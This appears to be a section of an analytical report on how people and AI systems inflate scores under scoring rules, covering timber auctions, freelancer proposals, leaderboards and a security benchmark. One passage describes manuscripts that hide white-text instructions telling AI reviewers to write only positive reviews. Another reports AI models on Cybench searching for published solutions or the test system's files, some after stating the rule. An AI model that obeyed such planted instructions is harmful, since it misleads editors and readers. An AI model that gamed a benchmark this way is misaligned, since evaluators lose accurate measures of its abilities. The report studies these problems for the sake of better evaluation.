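In the theory, a single number describes how good each submitter is at gaming. In the Kenya experiment, someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9%, so an evaluator couldn't have identified the best gamers by asking about their skills. Differences between people were also largest for behaviours that were easiest to change on average, so evaluators can't assume that everyone will use an easy trick equally.

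Most of the ordinary rule's extra error when public probably came from people responding very differently from one another. The rule paid people only 42 cents more than the robust rule on average, which is far too little to explain the extra error. This doesn't fit a twofold range in ability, which is fairly modest. If ability followed a bell curve with that range, its standard deviation would be about a quarter of its average, and most inflation would be common to everyone and would not affect a ranking.

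One reason may be that people differ in whether they try at all. The caption experiment showed a similar split, with a small group pasting text almost every time and most workers rarely or never doing so. As in the earlier calculation about drafts, such a split does more damage than the same effort by everyone. It also helps explain why the Kenyan model overestimated the harm, predicting an error of $7.78 for the public ordinary rule when the actual error was $4.64. A model fitted to simple rewards for one behaviour may overestimate the effort people make when they face a formula with three behaviours. Participants also responded less to penalties than to rewards, and the model does not account for this difference.

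How willing people are to game a score also depends on who is judging. If the pasting result holds up, replacing a human judge with an AI makes shortcuts more attractive even when they are no easier to take. An evaluator who measured score inflation under human review and then switched to an AI grader would therefore start with a wrong estimate of how willing submitters are to game the score.

Measuring these costs doesn't always take a field experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), and they saw little difference between behaviours whose measured costs differed a hundredfold. Yet by the model's predictions, an income rule built on these guesses would have achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement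 when public, though the same approach gained nothing for intelligence.

None of the three experiments establishes whether weaker submitters are better at gaming, a question that matters a great deal in Frankel and Kartik's model. Björkegren and colleagues let gaming ability vary with technical skill and treated the remaining variation as unrelated to people's natural behaviour. An evaluator could investigate the question by taking submissions whose true quality it already knows, offering a random half of the submitters a reward for raising their scores without changing the substance, and checking whether those with weaker submissions gained more.

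## Evidence from scoring systems in use

The people in those experiments had modest sums at stake. But logging companies in the American Northwest worked under a scoring rule for many years on contracts that averaged more than half a million dollars, and the government later measured what it had actually sold them.

### Timber bids that exploit a wrong estimate

Before the US Forest Service sells the right to harvest trees on a tract of public land, it surveys the tract and publishes the estimated volume of each species. Companies then bid a price per unit for each species. Each bid's score is the sum of its prices multiplied by the estimated volumes, and the highest score wins. But the winner pays for the volumes it actually removes, so the estimated payment is the bid's measured quality and the actual payment is its true quality.

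*Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) gives an example in which the Forest Service expects equal amounts of Douglas fir and western hemlock, but a company's own survey suggests that 60% of the timber is fir. The company can bid the same price for both species or shift its bid towards hemlock, which the Service has overestimated. The table shows average amounts per unit of timber.

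| Bid for fir and hemlock | Score | Payment if 60% is fir | Payment if 65% is fir | Payment if 40% is fir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 and $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 and $150 | $100 | $90 | $85 | $110 |

The shifted bid gets the same score and saves the company $10 per unit if its survey is right. A company that shifts its bid the wrong way pays more than it bid, as the last column shows.

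Athey and Levin compared bids with harvests in 697 timber sales in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990. The Forest Service's estimate of the species mix was off by more than five percentage points in 45% of them. In the 480 sales where the error exceeded 2.5 points, the winner had clearly shifted its bid in the profitable direction 233 times and in the wrong direction 138 times. Where the estimate was nearly exact, the split was 87 to 82. So the companies had some information about the species mix that the Service lacked, but they were often wrong.

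Winning bids averaged $125 per thousand board feet, the usual unit of timber volume, and winners paid about $3.50 less than they had bid. That gap overstates the public's loss, because companies that expected to save money also bid more. An extra five points of error widened the gap by about $4 but raised the winning bid by about $3.20, so the Service lost about $0.76. The estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about $3.70.

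Competition probably worked this well because the bidders were similarly good at exploiting errors. The median bidder had taken part in 112 auctions, and large companies showed no consistent advantage over small ones. In the invented two-firm model, the buyer lost heavily because one firm could inflate its score far more easily than the other.

Some sales may still have gone to the company with the best survey instead of the one that valued the timber most. Nobody can tell how often this happened, because the sales data don't include what each tract was worth to each bidder. In 17% of sales, a losing bid would have brought in more money at the volumes actually harvested, but the shortfall was only 1.7% of total revenue, and companies would have bid differently under another rule. Some winners may also have destroyed low-grade trees to avoid paying for them, though Athey and Levin found little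 sign that this explains the pattern.

In 1993 the Service restricted the most lopsided bids. The ratio of a company's price for any one species to the official minimum price could be at most twice the ratio for its whole bid. If fir and hemlock had equal minimum prices, the cap in the example would be $200, so the shifted bid would still be legal. The rule matters more for minor species. Without it, a company could put most of its bid on a species that made up a tenth of the estimated volume, where a small error in the estimate makes a large difference.

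### Price-fixing rings and noisy scores

Takahashi found that uncertain evaluations raised prices in Florida, where reviewers disagreed widely about the same design. Such uncertainty may lower prices when bidders collude.

Japan's ministry of land and infrastructure used to give each construction contract to the lowest bidder. From 2005 it gradually switched to a score equal to quality points divided by price. A proposal that met the basic requirements received 100 points, and a better one could earn up to 110 at first and 170 by 2007. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) reports that winning bids averaged 94.7% of the maximum allowed price in price-only auctions and 89.5% in scoring auctions. For large contracts, the figures were 96.0% and 88.0%.

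If the firms had been competing, scoring should have raised prices, because it rewards firms for offering extra quality, which costs money. Noise in the points could lead a competitive winner to bid somewhat lower, but in Ortner and colleagues' model it can't lower the second-lowest price, which also fell. They conclude that the firms had been colluding and that scoring made collusion harder.

A ring decides in advance who will win, and the other members bid higher prices. In a price-only auction, a member who wants to steal the contract has to cut its price. The ministry publishes all the bids, so the others will notice and can start a price war. When proposals are also scored, a member can instead cheat by submitting a better proposal. Suppose the chosen winner bids 95% of the maximum price and gets 110 points, while another member bids the agreed 97%. The second member can still win if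 its proposal gets 113 points. The ministry publishes the points but not the proposals, so the rest of the ring can't tell whether the member betrayed them or the reviewers were generous.

The ministry also opened most of its auctions to all qualified firms around the same time, which could have lowered prices by itself. But in six of Japan's nine regions, nearly all large contracts were already open, and their prices still fell around the time the ministry introduced scoring. Changes in the maximum prices don't explain the drop either. Among 758 contracts that the ministry offered every year, the average maximum price barely changed, yet winning bids fell from 95.6% of the maximum in 2005 to 92.7% in 2006, when 45% of these contracts switched to scoring.

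Ortner and colleagues infer collusion from the prices, so the evidence for it is indirect. The points also rate proposals rather than finished roads, so the lower prices don't establish that the public got better value.

Their argument implies that replacing human reviewers with a more consistent AI grader could help a ring of colluding bidders. If the same proposal always earned the same points, the published points would reveal much more about what each member had proposed. A buyer that suspects collusion might then have to keep the losers' points private, which would reduce accountability somewhat.

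### What cover letters revealed before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. This process resembles a scoring auction without an announced rule, since each employer decides how to weigh price against apparent quality. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

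A language model answered nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job. Five questions measured how well the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, and these counted double. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The model rated all the proposals from before ChatGPT's release and about 39% of the later ones. The platform's click records also showed how long workers took between opening a job post and applying.

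Before ChatGPT, a worker's proposals scored higher when she spent more time on them, and hired workers who had spent more time were more likely to complete the job successfully. Tailoring a proposal therefore signaled ability, because it took effort and more capable workers did it more often. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals with one click. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took less time scored higher.

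| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Median time per application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as one extra point | $9.20 | $3.30 |

The last row, calculated from Galdin and Silbert's estimates, shows that a point lost almost two-thirds of its value to employers. The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, presumably because only some workers used AI, so a high score could reflect either real interest in the job or the use of AI.

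To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had to choose mainly on price.

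These percentages are the predicted effect of losing the signal completely. Real proposals kept about a third of their influence, so the actual effect was probably smaller. The model also estimates ability indirectly, from the prices workers asked and the time they spent applying.

Employers as a group gained slightly in the simulation because average wages fell by 5%. A funder or journal offering a fixed reward would have no such saving to offset choosing worse candidates.

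A second study of the same platform, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), also found that cover letters became less informative. Employers responded by giving more weight to a worker's past jobs on the platform. The study found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed over six months. This is consistent with the simulation's results on ability, since employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people.

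Trattner and LaRosa expect grant panels to respond by giving more weight to applicants' past work. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage. On Freelancer.com, workers who had not yet been hired sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers have tried to influence AI reviewers much more directly, by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for papers not yet peer reviewed. According to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*, the researchers used white text or tiny fonts to tell AI tools to write only positive reviews or to leave out weaknesses. Smithsonian magazine reports that the lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and that one paper dated from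 December 2024.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Some prompts were a single command, while others gave the AI a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

Eighteen papers are a tiny share of what researchers post online, but the true number could be much higher. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar ones, and authors can include an instruction in the version they submit for review, then delete it before they post the paper. Academica, citing *Nature*, says nobody knows how often AI reviewers obey such instructions, and the reports don't identify any paper that a journal or conference accepted because of one.

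Some of the authors said they were trying to catch reviewers who relied on AI. That is a weak defence of an instruction to praise the paper, because an instruction to include an unusual but harmless phrase would have exposed the same reviewers without improving the author's chances.

Elsevier prohibits reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it. Under a ban, a hidden instruction can benefit an author only if the reviewer is also breaking the rules, which makes both offences less likely to be discovered. A conference that runs its own AI reviewer has more control because it can search every submission for invisible text before the AI reads it.

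*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* notes that some venues have begun to include AI assessments in their review process. It adds that venues can ban hidden instructions and punish authors who use them, but that an abstract reworded to get a better score from an AI reviewer looks like ordinary editing. The known cases include only the most conspicuous method, so they are a poor guide to how many authors write for AI reviewers.

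### Choosing which model to show on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. Users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. The evaluators are people, but developers have similar incentives to those they would have under an AI grader, because they can learn what the voters like.

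*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let developers test several versions of a model in private and publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

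Developers who test many versions of a model raise the same problem as the grant applicants with many drafts discussed earlier, but how much they gain is disputed. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, though elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena replied that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated models differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose those differences arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation of identical models, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

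Arena's figure measures only luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind the reply, says that when versions differ in quality, helping developers find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair objection to the 100 points, but luck alone can still change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 21 points. As Arena pointed out, chance could easily produce that difference, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. If those margins are 95% intervals, a developer that tested 27 identical copies and reported the best score would gain about 21 points on average.

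Arena can remove this kind of luck by collecting new votes after a model's release. But new votes don't help if the developer has chosen or trained a version to please voters, because the next voters will probably like the same things. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that the result doesn't apply to its leaderboard because the benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI grader. This difference weakens the result as evidence about Arena, but it makes the result more relevant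 to systems that use AI graders.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions and shares the results only with the developer. Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. All developers may use private testing, as Arena says they always could, but a company that can build 27 versions will benefit more than a university that can build one. Meta's private scores remain unpublished, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained from private testing.

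### Looking up the answers to a security test

AI developers also report scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. Many solutions are online. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models web access and 23 of these challenges, then checked how the models reached their answers. They counted a model as cheating if it searched for a published solution or looked for the answer in the test system's files.

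| Instruction to the model | Passes | Passes with cheating | Passes without cheating | Attempts that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 | 33.0% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 | 18.6% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 | 8.5% |

The middle row covers 21 models, because one model's run was invalid. Without any instruction, all but one of the models cheated at least once. Under the strictest instruction, eight still passed at least one challenge by cheating. Attempts that involved searching the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but attempts that involved searching the test system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched the test system before began to do so. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

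Cheating inflated the scores unevenly, which hid large differences between models. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 challenges, but Opus passed only 8 of them without cheating, compared with 15 for GPT-5.5.

Those lower numbers understate the models' ability. When told to solve the challenges legitimately, Opus passed 20 without cheating and GPT-5.5 passed 17, a gap that could easily be chance because each model attempted each challenge only once per instruction. Opus had apparently looked up many answers that it could have worked out. Across all the models, the 210 passes in the first row are 59% more than the 132 without cheating, but only 21% more than the 174 under the strictest instruction. The 21% figure is probably closer to how much cheating overstated what the models could do.

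It is debatable whether the first row describes cheating, since nobody had told those models not to search the web. Either way, the score is inflated for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a system by itself. Even the 174 may be somewhat too high, because the challenges date from 2022 to 2024 and an audit of a model's actions can't detect a solution the model reproduces from its training data.

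Kouremetis and colleagues recommend the instructions as a free first step, but consider it safer to cut off internet access and use unreleased challenges, as a private benchmark does. They reviewed reports from the four developers in their study that evaluate their models' hacking abilities, and none of the reports described checking the results for cheating.

### Who knew the rule, and who checked the result

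The cases differ in what submitters knew, what they had to do to inflate their scores, and whether anyone later checked true quality. The table omits the Japanese auctions because that study was about collusion rather than inflated scores.

| | What submitters knew | What inflation required | Later check on true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber sales | The exact formula | A survey costing about $3,800, and the risk of being wrong | Yes, for all timber removed |
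| Cover letters | Only what employers seemed to like | A few seconds and a paid subscription | Only for workers who got the job |
| Hidden instructions | That some reviewers used AI | One sentence, and the risk of exposure | None reported |
| Leaderboard | The published method | Building and testing more versions | No, only more votes |
| Security test | The task, and sometimes a ban on cheating | A web search | Yes, through an audit |

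Secrecy gave little protection. Even without seeing a scoring formula, freelancers could guess that employers liked tailored letters, and authors could guess that an AI reviewer might follow instructions.

Inflating timber bids was the most expensive form of inflation, but also one of the most evenly spread. Companies rarely bid without a survey, so most had some chance of spotting the Service's errors, and competition returned most of the gain to the public. As in the Kenyan experiment, an easy method wasn't used by everyone on the platform. Its writing tool took a few seconds to use, but workers used it for only 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release. Others may have used outside tools, which the platform couldn't see.

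Checking the outcome of a decision is useful even when it is too late to change the decision. The Forest Service could measure its losses from lopsided bids because it counted the timber as it left the forest. An employer on Freelancer.com, like a research funder, learns how the applicants it chose performed but not how the others would have.
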